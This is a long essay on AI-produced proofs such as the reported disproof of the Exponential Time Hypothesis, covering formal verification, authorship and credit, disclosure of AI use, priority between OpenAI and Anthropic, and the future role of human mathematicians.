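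People who formalised proofs by hand had to understand what they were typing. Hales, who led the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture on packing spheres, estimates that its roughly 500,000 lines took about 20 years of human work. Anthropic's models wrote 13 million lines for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Much more mathematics now has machine-checked proofs, but people no longer have to understand a proof to produce one.

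OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture came with a Lean certificate, so Dana Moshkovitz knew she would not waste effort reading about a false theorem. The certificate did not help her read the proof, though, and she needed AI help to do so. In messages that Aaronson published, she described asking Astra, OpenAI's model, what the paper proves about how reliably its central test accepts good inputs and rejects bad ones. Astra pieced the answer together from claims scattered across the paper. She found that the proof depends on a recursive code unlike those researchers normally use, and she still suspects that a more natural proof exists.

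The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge announced, which runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean, is a more extreme case. The astrophysicist Angela Collier mocked the idea of claiming credit for a proof that neither its owner nor anyone else could check. *When science communicators spread misinformation* (sunshowers, 2026) replies that anyone can check it, because the purpose of a formal system is to make a proof's validity independent of whether anyone understands it. I think this is right. Lean users rushed to run Breitner's checker on the proof, and its length adds far more work for the computer than for a person reading the statement. That statement is easier to check than the statement of the classification of finite simple groups, which needs thousands of lines of definitions.

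Understanding will take much longer, because Aaronson expects that mathematicians will be satisfied only when they can explain and reconstruct the ideas for themselves.

The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture shows that AI-written proofs need not be obscure. It concerns polynomials of degree d whose inputs are bits and whose values lie between 0 and 1. The conjecture states that if such a polynomial varies by more than a negligible amount, some bit has a substantial influence on its value, at least 1 divided by a fixed power of d. A short argument then shows that if a quantum algorithm reads its input T times, an ordinary computer can find the answer for most inputs with a number of look-ups polynomial in T. The quantum algorithm's probability of answering "yes" is given by a polynomial of degree at most 2T, so the ordinary computer can look up the most influential bit, substitute its value, and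 repeat until the polynomial is nearly constant.

In early November the start-up Physical Superintelligence announced that it had used an internal Claude model to prove the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, gives two reasons for believing the proof, although he had not yet understood it himself. It has a Lean certificate, and human experts had already gone through it and understood it. Four of them, at MIT and Stanford, had written an exposition. In 2019 Aaronson had blogged about an attempted proof that turned out to be wrong.

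One example isn't enough to tell why this proof was so much easier to absorb. Experts may have had a head start, since Physical Superintelligence told Aaronson about the result several weeks before announcing it. A proof is also easier to follow when it extends work the reader already knows. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen cites the Lean proof as his reason for presuming that OpenAI's solution to one of his favourite problems is correct. He still needs time to digest it, but he can already see that it begins where his 2016 paper stopped.

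### Who should do which checks?

Before it publishes, a company should compile the code, list the axioms, and run several independent checkers. It should state plainly which of the paper's theorems the code covers, as OpenAI did in its ETH scope note. This routine work should fall to the company because it knows its own files best and its models can do most of the work cheaply. The company should also keep the formal statement in a short, separate file, as Anthropic did, so that an outsider can read it in one sitting.

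Outsiders should then repeat the compilation, but they may need the company's help because a university department may not have a powerful enough computer to spare. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to examine its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own computer ran out of memory. He could compile the code only after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

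AI systems are useful for finding mismatches between a paper and its code. In one exchange that Bastounis and colleagues reproduce, ChatGPT took less than four minutes to find the mismatch between m + 4 and m + 5 derivatives. A specialist can quickly confirm such a mismatch but might need days to find it. An AI system's report that everything matches is less reliable, particularly when it comes from copies of the model that wrote the proof, as with Anthropic's ETH paper, because the copies may repeat the original misreading. A rival company's model would be a better reviewer, though models trained on much the same texts could still share an error.

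People who know the subject should decide whether a formal statement means what mathematicians intend, ideally before any model attempts the problem. *Lean Eval*, a benchmark for formal mathematics, already works this way. People write the trusted statements once, and a program called a comparator then checks whether a submission proves them. If complexity theorists had agreed on a formal statement of ETH in advance, both companies could have worked from it, and outsiders would have had only one set of definitions to read. This would be harder in fields where mathlib lacks the basic definitions. For example, a proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines of definitions.

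None of these checks will satisfy a reader who wants to know a theorem is true without trusting anyone. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman writes that he believes results verified in Lean, but that this is "basically an appeal to authority". He doesn't consider that he knows them until he has studied the proofs. By that standard, though, most mathematicians don't know most of the theorems they use. Lean is also an unusually good authority, because anyone with a large enough computer can rerun its checks.

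The checks that require human judgement also take fairly little time. If a specialist needed half a day to compare a formal statement with its paper, checking all 290 of OpenAI's formalised theorems would take one specialist about seven months of work.

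## Who should get credit for a theorem found by an AI?

OpenAI's 67-page ETH paper lists "OPENAI" as its only author (Hermes, *ETH Is Dead*, 2026). Anthropic's paper lists only Claude, the company's model. Neither byline names a person. Researchers who cite the papers have kept these bylines. The reference list of *Subexponential-Time Provers for Sparse #SAT* has entries for "OpenAI" and "Claude (Anthropic)", and *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) cites both papers in the same way.

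Anthropic's phrase "no human input", which Novaknown quotes, describes only the discovery. People built the model, and somebody presumably set it to work on ETH or on a list of problems that included it. OpenAI's byline covers a model and an unknown number of people, because a team spent ten days rewriting the first version. OpenAI has declined academic credit, so its name on the paper is more a label of origin than a claim to credit.

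Anthropic's paper is posted on Hexagon, a new repository for mathematics and theoretical computer science. Moderators screen each deposit, but nobody reviews it for correctness. Hexagon's listings use the phrase "Contributed by", which could let a person take responsibility for a deposit without claiming to have written it.

### Who may sign a paper?

Many mathematicians want to reserve authorship for people. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which a working group of 16 academics published on 2 June 2026, says that "Credit and responsibility continue to belong to humans within the mathematical community" and that automated systems should receive neither. It adds that AI "may obscure, but does not replace, the collective human labor behind a result". The group's reason is that mathematicians judge one another on merit, which requires specific authors who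 take credit for a result and answer for its correctness. The International Mathematical Union endorsed the declaration, and more than 4,400 people have signed it.

Michael Harris, a member of the group, calls the rule "a political statement, and not a strict logical deduction" in Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship*. He uses "political" in Aristotle's sense, to mean concerned with the common good. He was answering mathematicians who had refused to sign because they thought a system that generates a valid proof should sometimes count as its author. If Harris is right, the rule should be judged by its effects rather than by the meaning of the word "author".

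Most academic publishers follow a similar rule from the Committee on Publication Ethics, which holds that AI tools cannot be authors, as Fortnow noted on Computational Complexity in May 2026. The committee's 2023 statement gives practical reasons: a tool can't take responsibility for a paper, declare a conflict of interest or manage copyright. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors adopted the same rule that year. A journal that follows these rules could not publish Anthropic's paper with its present byline.

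Naming a company as the author gets around the ban on naming tools as authors. Fortnow discusses Sébastien Bubeck's case for crediting OpenAI as a whole. The obvious argument for this is that hundreds of people contribute to a frontier model, and nobody can work out which of them made a particular proof possible. Group names are also familiar in research. The paper by Brunner and colleagues on what should replace ETH lists "MIT Hardness Group" first, but it then names seven people, while OpenAI's author list has only the group.

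Fortnow would list the company as an author only while its model is internal. Once the model is released, he regards it as a tool, and a researcher who solves an open problem with it, "even with a single prompt", should disclose its role but need not add the company as an author. On this view, OpenAI and Anthropic both belong as authors on their ETH papers, and Khanna, Putterman and Song are properly credited with their network algorithm because the model that supplied its main ideas was on public sale. Oddly, the same proof by the same model would have different authors depending on whether the model had been released. The rule still has some merit, because outsiders can test what a released model contributes, and its users chose a problem that anyone else could have chosen.

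Naming the model is accurate, since Claude found Anthropic's algorithm. Mathematicians have differed on whether to list a computer as an author. Doron Zeilberger of Rutgers University has for decades listed his as a co-author, under the name Shalosh B. Ekhad. When William McCune's program EQP settled the Robbins problem, an algebra question from the 1930s, McCune signed the 1997 paper himself. But "Claude" is rather vague, because Anthropic has given that name to many models. The one that disproved ETH is an internal research version.

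### Disclosing AI use without making it an author

Most mathematicians who use AI leave it off the byline and describe what it did. The paper on sparse #SAT is typical. Its authors say in the acknowledgments that they used ChatGPT and Claude to explore proof ideas and refine the exposition, and that they take full responsibility for the content.

Disclosures of AI use have quickly become common. The share of math preprints acknowledging it rose from 4% in April to 25% in August, according to Abrishami's *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*, written for the research group Epoch AI. By late November about half of new mathematics papers disclosed AI contributions, according to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* Some of the rise must come from authors who were already using AI and began to admit it, particularly after the Leiden Declaration asked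 them to. In August only 6% of preprints credited AI with a substantial research contribution, or about one in four of those that mentioned it.

Whether mathematicians disclose their use of AI still depends largely on their conscience. De Bie (2026), in *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, describes checking every new paper in two fields during one week in September for an AI statement, and planning to write politely to authors about their duty to report their methods. Kretschmer (2026), in *On AI Disclosures*, wants journals and conferences to require detailed statements. His essay begins with one, which lists using AI to check facts, search for legal precedents and help him remember words.

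A good reason to require disclosure rather than request it is that, if committees think less of a theorem because AI helped with it, honest authors lose out to those who keep quiet. Authors could still lie under a mandate, but omitting the AI's role would then be misconduct. A disclosure also has to be specific to be useful, because "we used ChatGPT" could mean that the model corrected the grammar or that it found the proof.

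### Who answers for mistakes?

Novaknown recalls that László Babai's algorithm for deciding whether two networks have the same structure (graph isomorphism) stood for 14 months before Harald Helfgott found a serious error in it. Babai withdrew his claim about the running time and repaired the proof within days. He could do this because he understood the argument, and he had good reason to hurry because his reputation was at stake.

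A model might well repair such an error faster than Babai did, but it has no ongoing duty to do so. Somebody has to run it and give it the objection, and the company that owns it can retire it at any time. This is a strong argument against listing a model as a paper's only author.

The objection that an AI cannot take responsibility for a paper is much weaker against crediting a company. OpenAI withdrew faulty papers from its October collection and repaired others, as a responsible author would. Lean also makes errors in the main theorem unlikely, though someone still has to take responsibility for the prose, the citations and the match between the formal statement and the paper.

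Medical journals use a guarantor, a named person who vouches for the whole work. An Anthropic employee could have served as guarantor of the ETH paper without claiming to have found the algorithm. That person would have had to read the formal statement and compare it with the paper before publication. By Anthropic's own account, no person was known to have done this. A guarantor would have improved the paper and given readers someone to write to.

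### Naming a person who did not find the proof

Naming a person as an author can mislead readers more than leaving them out. Anthropic has described how a research version of Claude found a new lower bound while working on the Riemann hypothesis. Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, asked it to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, which checked their work numerically and reviewed one another's work. His messages were mostly encouragement, such as "believe in yourself".

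Sumner contributed something, because the first attempt had failed and there would have been no second one without him. But readers of a paper under his name alone would assume he could explain the proof, and a university might invite him to lecture on it. A contribution statement like Anthropic's is much more informative than a byline.

Other cases are harder to judge from the outside. Pagel (2026) reports in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* that the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis as work he had done with Claude. Trombetti (2026) asks in *ProofForum* who has contributed what when a person picks a problem, writes hundreds of prompts and selects the final argument, while the system produces the mathematics. He has built a website where mathematicians can examine such results and attribute them openly.

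The Leiden rule doesn't require anyone to invent a human author. Harris argues on Silicon Reckoner that journals can limit authorship to humans while mathematicians keep citing AI results that appear elsewhere. This would work for ETH, since people already cite both companies' preprints. But it would distort the published record, because journals could accept the later refutation by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass but would have to refuse the two earlier ones. A student who searched only journals might conclude that Mazor and Pass disproved ETH first.

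### Authorship as evidence of skill

Committees that award jobs and prizes use authorship to estimate ability, and these estimates become less reliable when AI can do the work. In a hypothetical field, one candidate in ten is exceptional, and exceptional candidates solve a certain kind of problem 30% of the time while the others solve it 3% of the time. A candidate who has solved one then has a 53% chance of being exceptional. If AI raises the success rates to 60% and 40%, that chance falls to 14%. The evidence weakens whenever AI multiplies the success rate of the other candidates by a larger factor than that of the exceptional ones.

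It is hard to judge a candidate's ability from papers written with an unknown amount of machine help. Listing an AI as an author of the ETH papers does not solve this problem, because those papers have no human candidate to judge. In *Evaluating mathematical merit*, Guo (2026) proposes subtracting every part of a paper that standard AI tools can reproduce, even if a person did that part by hand. People would get credit for what remains, such as choosing the problem, reformulating it decisively, creating concepts or taking responsibility for the mathematics.

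Guo's rule gives a sensible answer for Anthropic's disproof. Nobody on the staff gets credit for the algorithm, and Impagliazzo and Paturi keep their credit for posing the problem. However, the rule is hard to apply to ordinary papers. What AI tools can reproduce changes from month to month, so a proof that took real ingenuity in April might earn no credit in November. A referee testing a paper also needs a model that has not had access to it. The rule might help a committee compare recent candidates who have explained their methods, but it would be unfair to use it to rank careers.

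Prizes are simpler because they can go unclaimed. Paul Erdős offered money for a solution to the unit distance problem, which is to find how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. An internal OpenAI model disproved the belief that arrangements based on square grids were essentially the best. Such prizes were presumably meant in part to encourage young mathematicians, and paying a company would not do that.

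### The earlier researchers

Both disproofs rest on human work. Impagliazzo and Paturi posed the question in a paper that built on their work with Francis Zane, as Computational Complexity notes. To learn which problems were as hard as 3-SAT, the three also showed in 2001 how to translate many problems into 3-SAT so that a subexponential algorithm for 3-SAT gives one for each of them. Now that 3-SAT has such an algorithm, their translations give subexponential algorithms for Vertex Cover, Independent Set and a large class of other problems.

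The translations into 3-SAT don't give faster algorithms for every problem. The paper on monotone local search considers problems whose solutions must form a connected network. The natural way to express this in 3-SAT uses about n log n variables, where n is the number of points. With that many variables, the new running time has an exponent of roughly n √log n log log n, which makes it slower than trying all 2^n subsets. The consequences of the AI result therefore depend on theorems that humans proved 25 years ago, and people are still working out which problems those theorems cover.

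The methods also draw on earlier work. In 1992, Carsten Lund, Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan published a famous paper that replaced the logical operations in a formula with arithmetic, so that the number of satisfying assignments became a sum of a polynomial's values. OpenAI's interpolation algorithm starts with the same step. The paper on sparse #SAT cites the 1992 work alongside both disproofs. OpenAI's appendix and Anthropic's paper both use tensor networks, which physicists studying quantum systems with many particles brought into wide use.

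None of these people disproved ETH, and listing them as coauthors would be absurd. They should be cited, but models cite prior work badly. Harris complains that the first problem in an earlier OpenAI collection, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, lacks a reference. According to Torres (2026), in *No. 031* of the newsletter The Hallway Track, Terence Tao opened a public hub on 24 October where volunteers revise the write-ups from OpenAI's October release, including their incomplete citations. Academics are again doing unpaid work on a company's papers, in this case to secure credit for their colleagues.

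Some intellectual debts are hard to cite even when people want to acknowledge them. Yuen thinks the OpenAI proof that extended his work used tricks "probably known, in some collective fashion, to operator theorists and functional analysts". The Leiden Declaration asks authors to search for the sources that made a result possible, and to say so when they can't find a satisfactory attribution. A company could follow that advice more easily than most academics, since its models can search the literature for days.

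Bachman argues in *The Leiden Declaration* that careful citation will not preserve credit for long. Mathematicians cite the results they use directly, but rarely the results behind those. A future paper that uses a faster algorithm for Vertex Cover might cite OpenAI and Claude but leave out the 2001 translations. As AI proofs accumulate, new papers will be more steps removed from the human results they depend on. Human theorems have always displaced older human theorems in this way, but the displaced authors had once been cited for new results themselves. If most new results come from AI, young researchers may never get that chance.

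### Credit for explaining and simplifying

Mathematicians have sometimes highly rewarded a new proof of a known theorem. Jacques Hadamard and Charles-Jean de la Vallée Poussin proved the prime number theorem in 1896 using complex analysis. Atle Selberg won a Fields Medal in 1950 partly for his share in an elementary proof of the same theorem.

Separate papers can divide the credit, as they did for OpenAI's unit distance result. Outside mathematicians checked the proof and explained it in a companion paper. Will Sawin of Princeton then improved the bound in a single-author paper. Fortnow points out that authors often merge papers when one quickly improves on another. If that happened here, he would have no better idea than to list Sawin and OpenAI as coauthors.

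The papers that people have written on ETH differ in what they add. Shiva Kintali, who works at the chip company NVIDIA, cut OpenAI's proof to 22 pages, as 新智元 reports. He also added worked examples to help others follow the argument, and he deserves credit for this exposition. Mazor and Pass claim the main ideas of their elementary refutation as their own in their statement on AI use, which Cook quotes. They can therefore claim the usual credit for a new proof, but not for the discovery that ETH is false.

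Majdoddin refuted the hypothesis about satisfying as many clauses as possible, which Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams had proposed. The companies' theorems already implied that the hypothesis was false, but readers who care about it learned this from him. He should get the credit for that observation, as he would if humans had disproved ETH.

According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, undergraduates at the California Institute of Technology planned a contest in which 100 teams would attack open problems with AI, and Anthropic agreed to give them a million dollars in computing credits. An open letter with about 2,000 signatures objected, partly because "AI companies will take credit for the effort of talented undergrads". The organisers and their critics then agreed on a different contest, to find new proofs of old results. Finding a better proof of a known theorem is a good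 exercise because nobody can win by being the first to learn the answer. Some teams would have two months to write up their work with mentors. Both AI companies left the project.

### Priority between OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI announced its disproof first, and its manuscript has the earlier date, but both companies say they found the core algorithm on 16 October.

Mathematicians usually share the credit when a result is found independently. Stephen Cook published his theorem on satisfiability in 1971 and Leonid Levin published his in 1973, but the result carries both names because they had worked independently. The two disproofs of ETH came only hours apart, and the companies' main algorithms differ enough that copying is unlikely. It is fair to write that OpenAI and Anthropic disproved ETH independently and that OpenAI announced first. Researchers already do much the same. Majdoddin,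 for example, opens his paper by stating that two papers refuted the hypothesis, and cites both.

Who proved a theorem first matters more to the companies' publicity than to science. Credit for being first rewards scientists for making discoveries and sharing them promptly, but AI models work without this incentive. András Juhász of the University of Oxford argues in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that the goal should be to expand public knowledge, whether people or AI systems make the discoveries. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, expect mathematicians to move away from an "ownership culture" centred on priority and publication records.

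Human researchers who use AI already have the same kind of tie. Scientific American describes how Seyoon Ragavan, a graduate student at MIT, sent a friend in California a new proof in quantum cryptography. The friend was in a meeting with his adviser, where he heard about another proof of the same result. Both groups had used AI, and both submitted preprints that day. Such coincidences will probably become common as more people put the same open questions to the same few models, and finishing a day or two earlier will then be very weak evidence of greater ability.

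## What is human expertise for once AI can prove hard theorems?

Rules about credit matter only if universities keep employing people to do research, and some researchers now doubt they will. Those who think human experts still have a place give four main reasons: people want to understand mathematics, they have to decide which parts of it matter, a society run largely by machines needs people who can question them, and the work is worth doing for its own sake. ETH is a good test of these reasons because the hypothesis is settled, so we can ask what an expert could still add.

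### The case that human research is ending

Computational Complexity's *The Future of Mathematics and Mathematicians* (2026) reports that in February a young aspiring scientist wrote to the bloggers Fortnow and Gasarch that AI models would "sooner rather than later" make people like him or her useless. By October, peers and some famous professors were telling doctoral students that "math is solved" and that they should leave while they could, according to Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University in Proofs and Prompts' *The Dialectical Theorem* (2026), a dialogue with Thomas Koberda. Kontorovich argues there that people will still do mathematics for money. *A critique of the mathematical economy* (Gutiérrez, 2026) notes that some already call mathematics dead.

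AI's progress has been hard on established researchers too. Hugo Duminil-Copin, a Fields medallist, found that OpenAI's October release claimed to settle every major open problem he had ever mentioned in public. He had expected to see a few of them, but "not all of them. Not all at once. Not with such nonchalance." Calegari (2026) quotes this lament and tries to answer it in *Mathematics has changed. Let's act like it*.

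The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton had predicted that "AI will get much better at mathematics than people", perhaps within ten years, because mathematics is a closed system with rules, like chess or Go. David Bessis, who left mathematical research more than 15 years ago and founded a machine-learning company, disputes the comparison. In *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026), published in April, he points out that mathematics, unlike chess and Go, has no opponent to beat. But he also imagined a "nuclear scenario" in which an AI company produced a two-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a year.

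Anthropic's 17.4 million lines arrived seven months later. Two days before the announcement, Bessis had given a talk to students and mathematicians at the École normale supérieure in Paris. He had polled his online followers for the talk, and only 40% of the 763 who voted expected an AI proof of the hypothesis by the end of 2027. In *Beyond the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) writes that "something" huge has ended and is "not coming back", though he does not think the game is over.

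Models can now prove many theorems that people could not, and nobody in this dispute has a good reason to expect that to reverse. That doesn't mean mathematics will run out of questions. Calegari, a number theorist, argues that the central problems in a field are only the natural boundaries of what people understand at the time. Solving them all would not finish number theory, just as the periodic table did not finish chemistry. The disproof of ETH raised new questions, such as how far below exponential the running time for 3-SAT can go. But new questions don't give people work if models can answer them too.

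### Understanding

The best-known account of mathematics as a search for understanding is *On proof and progress in mathematics* (Thurston, 1993). William Thurston, a Fields Medal winner, was replying to two colleagues who had proposed separating speculation from rigorous proof. He argued that they had misjudged what mathematicians produce. "What we are producing is human understanding," he wrote, and nobody is trying to meet a quota of theorems.

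Thurston's example is the derivative in calculus, which can be understood as the slope of a tangent, the speed at an instant, the best straight-line approximation to a curve, or what a curve looks like under an ever more powerful microscope. The differences between these ideas start to vanish once they are made precise, but Thurston remembered having to absorb each one separately. A computer needs only one definition to check proofs, but a person who knows several can recognise a derivative in more places.

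A proof can also be valuable for more than its conclusion. In the 1970s Roger Apéry proved that the infinite sum 1 + 1/8 + 1/27 + 1/64 + …, whose denominators are the cubes, cannot be written as a fraction of whole numbers. Calegari is much less interested in this result than in its proof, which he says has inspired him for over 30 years because it hints at an unexplained connection between two parts of mathematics.

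Thurston had seen a field lose people when he proved theorems faster than others could understand them. He began his career in the theory of foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, like the pages of a book. He quickly proved several dramatic theorems. Within a couple of years people were leaving, and colleagues told him, as a compliment, that he was killing the field. He thought plenty of good questions remained, but his papers were hard for newcomers to read, and he had already proved many of the theorems for which others could have earned credit.

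When Thurston moved on to the geometry of three-dimensional spaces, he changed his approach. He sent his course notes to about 1,200 people, concentrated on explaining how he thought, and did not rush to publish everything he could prove. Many others then found proofs of their own, and the field thrived. The comparison is Thurston's own, and the two subjects differed in other ways, but Calegari describes a similar case. After mathematicians announced the classification of finite simple groups in 1983, most of them moved on to other subjects, although they still could not explain why the Monster, the largest of the exceptional groups, exists. AI companies are now proving theorems in many fields at once the way Thurston did in foliations.

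If understanding was always the aim of mathematics, mathematicians rewarded it indirectly. Bessis describes an unwritten "honor code" under which definitions earned no credit, explaining other people's work counted against you, and the best jobs went to whoever proved the hardest theorems. The system worked because people could rarely prove a hard theorem without first inventing a new concept. A hard theorem was therefore good evidence of a new concept, and it was easier to judge than the concept itself.

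He offers his own career as an example. He made his name by solving a well-known conjecture about reflection groups, which describe certain kinds of symmetry. The solution depended on a definition from an earlier manuscript that he never submitted to a journal. He thinks the definition is the better piece of mathematics, and calls the David who solved the conjecture a "social parasite" on the David who wrote the definition.

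AI can prove a theorem without giving people new concepts to think with. Bessis mentions that in early 2026 the start-up Math Inc formalised Maryna Viazovska's Fields-medal-winning work on packing spheres in 8 and 24 dimensions. Volunteers had been working on the same project for years and wanted definitions and lemmas that others could reuse. Math Inc's proof was a block of about 200,000 lines with no such parts, and the volunteers had lost the reward for finishing first.

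Thurston's essay is good evidence that mathematicians valued understanding before they began to lose to AI at proving theorems, though outsiders may suspect otherwise. He wrote it when he considered formal proofs "out of reach and mostly irrelevant". But Bessis concedes that some mathematicians sincerely believe the point is to solve unsolved problems, and Gowers has defended that temperament.

Aaronson has a more practical reason for valuing understanding, which is that people who grasp the ideas in the new proofs can use them for other things. One example from his October list is a question that he and Greg Kuperberg posed in 2007. OpenAI's model showed that a quantum computer can efficiently carry out any operation on its quantum bits if it can consult a suitable "oracle", a black box that answers questions. The result could bear on problems such as decoding the radiation from a black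 hole, but only if someone finds an efficient way to build the oracle, and the paper does not give one. A reader has to know the field to see what is missing and why it matters.

A model that knows the field could also do this work. Windows on Theory warned in August that anyone who hopes AI is inherently incapable of posing problems, writing exposition or building theories is "bound to be disappointed". Dana Moshkovitz already needed a model's help to read the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. Etingof and Gerovitch propose that mathematicians interpret what AI produces and repair errors in the existing literature, but a model could do much of that too. Even Bessis expects machines to eventually surpass people at making sense of mathematics. Thurston's argument therefore establishes what mathematics is for, but it doesn't show that human experts will remain the best at serving that purpose.

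Part of the argument survives this objection, because people still have to learn mathematics to understand the theorems a company gives them. In *A beginning for mathematics*, Litt (2026) assumes that AI will soon be better than people at most or all of mathematics, and claims that human understanding can still grow. A month earlier, at a summit held at OpenAI, he had described the opposite outcome in *The End of Mathematics* (Litt, 2026), a story in which mathematical progress stalls despite superhuman AI. He does not predict this outcome, but he considers it "plausibly the default if academic mathematics does not adapt". Either way, the need for people to learn mathematics is a stronger argument for having students than for having researchers.

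Experts have already added much to our understanding of the disproof of ETH. Thurston estimated that a significant theorem usually fills a paper of 15 or 20 pages, which specialists can read in a few hours or days. OpenAI's paper has 67 pages, and the elementary refutation by Mazor and Pass has 18. On 21 November, less than four weeks after the disproof, Siggy, a blogger with a doctorate in physics, used a graduate-level exposition to outline the argument for general readers in *The disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis* (2026).

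Bernardo Subercaseaux's observation about Turing machines also required more than substituting numbers into OpenAI's theorem. The usual 3-SAT encoding of T steps of such a machine uses about T log T variables, and the extra logarithm more than cancels the new algorithm's gain, as it does for connected networks. Somebody had to avoid that logarithm to get the subexponential bound that Computational Complexity reports.

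These contributions show that experts were useful in the weeks after the disproof, but not that they were necessary. Mazor and Pass used ChatGPT extensively, and either company could have told its model to simplify the proof and list the consequences. A fair comparison would give one group of students an explanation written by experts and another group one written by a model, then test which group solves more new problems.

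### Deciding what matters

Aaronson calls the power to decide which mathematics is interesting "a final stronghold for human mathematicians" in his introduction to a guest post by Mark Braverman, a theoretical computer scientist at Princeton. In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, published on 4 December, Braverman (2026) objects to people asking what will happen to mathematics, as if mathematicians were spectators. He wants mathematicians to ask what they want to happen.

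His argument starts from the fact that all theorems are equally true and most have no direct practical use, so their importance must come from the value people give them. For decades mathematicians could avoid discussing this openly because they judged results mostly by difficulty. A result mattered if it overcame an obstacle that had stopped everyone else, or helped towards a goal the field already shared. When machines can overcome such obstacles on demand, difficulty no longer shows which results deserve attention, so mathematicians have to argue directly about which ones do.

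Mathematicians may also change their minds and value proofs less once proofs are easy to produce. If someone invented alchemy, Braverman writes, nobody would accuse appraisers of moving the goalposts when the price of gold collapsed the same day. AI can help mathematicians explore and evaluate, but it "cannot decide what matters to *us*". He thinks this follows from the nature of the question, however good the models become.

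The logic of this argument is hard to fault, but it supports mathematicians' right to decide what is interesting more clearly than it supports their jobs. Restaurant customers are the final authority on what they like, and nobody pays them for it. A good model could also learn to predict what mathematicians will find interesting. If its suggestions were usually right, mathematicians might accept them without much thought and seldom use their right to choose.

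Braverman would reply that a community is a credible judge only when "plenty of people are actively doing the work". This is plausible, since it is hard to tell whether a definition is useful without having needed one. Bessis quotes Peter Scholze, another Fields medallist, as saying that nobody can find the right definitions by pure thought, and that one has to find the problems that require them.

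Braverman tells his colleagues that their years of study gave them the judgement they now need. But they acquired much of it by proving theorems, and students now have less reason to do that. The Fields medallists feared this when they wrote about the loss of fertile ground.

It is also unclear who "us" includes. Mathematicians can decide among themselves which work to admire, but others also have a say in how much public money is spent on it. *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026), a post on Matt Baker's blog, doubts that mathematicians even agree on what their value to society is.

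Researchers now have to decide what to use in place of ETH, which is partly a matter of taste. Complexity theorists have to decide whether they still care about small differences between running times that nobody will ever observe, now that a machine has settled the most famous question of that kind. They are the natural authority on this, and a model could only inform their decision.

But they also have to forecast which replacement will last, and experts have a poor record at this, since Gasarch was right about only one of his four favourite assumptions. A wrong guess can affect many problems at once. Computational Complexity counted around 15 to 20 problems equivalent to 3SUM and about as many equivalent to APSP, so a faster algorithm for either one gave faster algorithms for its whole group. If a model made better forecasts, it would be sensible to follow them. People would still have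 to settle the questions of taste, but a few meetings a year might be enough for that.

### Keeping people in charge

Braverman also argues that even if AI builds everything from now on, people will need mathematics to stay in charge of what it builds, just as society needed mathematically trained people to build complex systems twenty years ago. If machines do most of the thinking and everyone defers to them blindly, he argues, nobody is governing. He therefore wants mathematicians, and a large number of people who are comfortable with numbers, spread across industry, government and daily life. He calls this "defense in depth", a security term for having several layers of protection in case one fails.

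An official who read in October that AI had overturned a foundation of computer science might reasonably have asked whether bank encryption was still safe. The disproof of ETH did not threaten it, but a government shouldn't have to take a company's word for that, and outsiders such as Stefan Szeider had calculated the size thresholds for themselves. An official who doesn't understand tensor networks needs an adviser who does and who has no stake in the answer.

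Only a handful of people did those calculations, so the example doesn't show that a country needs thousands of researchers. Braverman estimates that American universities have roughly 8,000 research mathematicians, but he uses the figure to argue about cost. He is answering the complaint that society wastes money on academic mathematicians. He thinks outsiders rarely press this complaint and civic-minded mathematicians believe it too readily. The figure is only about twice the number of general and operations managers in the paper wholesale business, which is 4,000.

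The sums are small. Assuming each researcher costs 250,000 dollars a year with overheads, all 8,000 would cost two billion dollars a year, or about six dollars per person in the United States. This is a good reason not to treat mathematics as a burden on the budget, but the low cost doesn't show that their work is useful.

The argument from government requires roughly 1,260 researchers, if each of the 63 main subjects in the standard classification of mathematics needs twenty independent experts. That is about a sixth of the present number. It may be more than necessary, since few of the subjects will ever bear on a public decision. But twenty experts may also be too few to sustain a subject. Thurston observed that most mathematicians have trouble staying excited about a subject without colleagues who share their excitement. When graduate students stopped entering foliations, few people were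 left who understood the field's most advanced results.

Most of Braverman's layers would consist of people who never do research, such as auditors, engineers, doctors and civil servants. They need good mathematics teachers far more than they need new theorems. Researchers may teach judgement better than other teachers do, but Braverman gives no evidence of this. Researchers also can't count on teaching to support them. Bessis cites Ashvin Swaminathan, a postdoctoral fellow at Harvard, who has had far fewer students come to office hours or ask for tutoring. Swaminathan also reports that students do very well on homework but much worse in exams, so they seem to need teaching as much as ever.

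A government might instead have one company's model check another company's claims, without any experts. That could work for much of the routine checking. But when the models reach different conclusions or make the same mistake, someone has to notice and decide what to do. Companies have much less reason to pay mathematicians who challenge their claims than those who improve their models, so if the public wants those claims challenged, it will probably have to pay the mathematicians itself.

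### The work itself

Thurston wrote that there is "a real joy in doing mathematics". He found it in discovering something new, rediscovering something old, learning a way of thinking from someone else, and explaining a familiar idea in a new way. Only the first requires a result that nobody knew before, so mathematicians can still enjoy the other three when AI can prove hard theorems.

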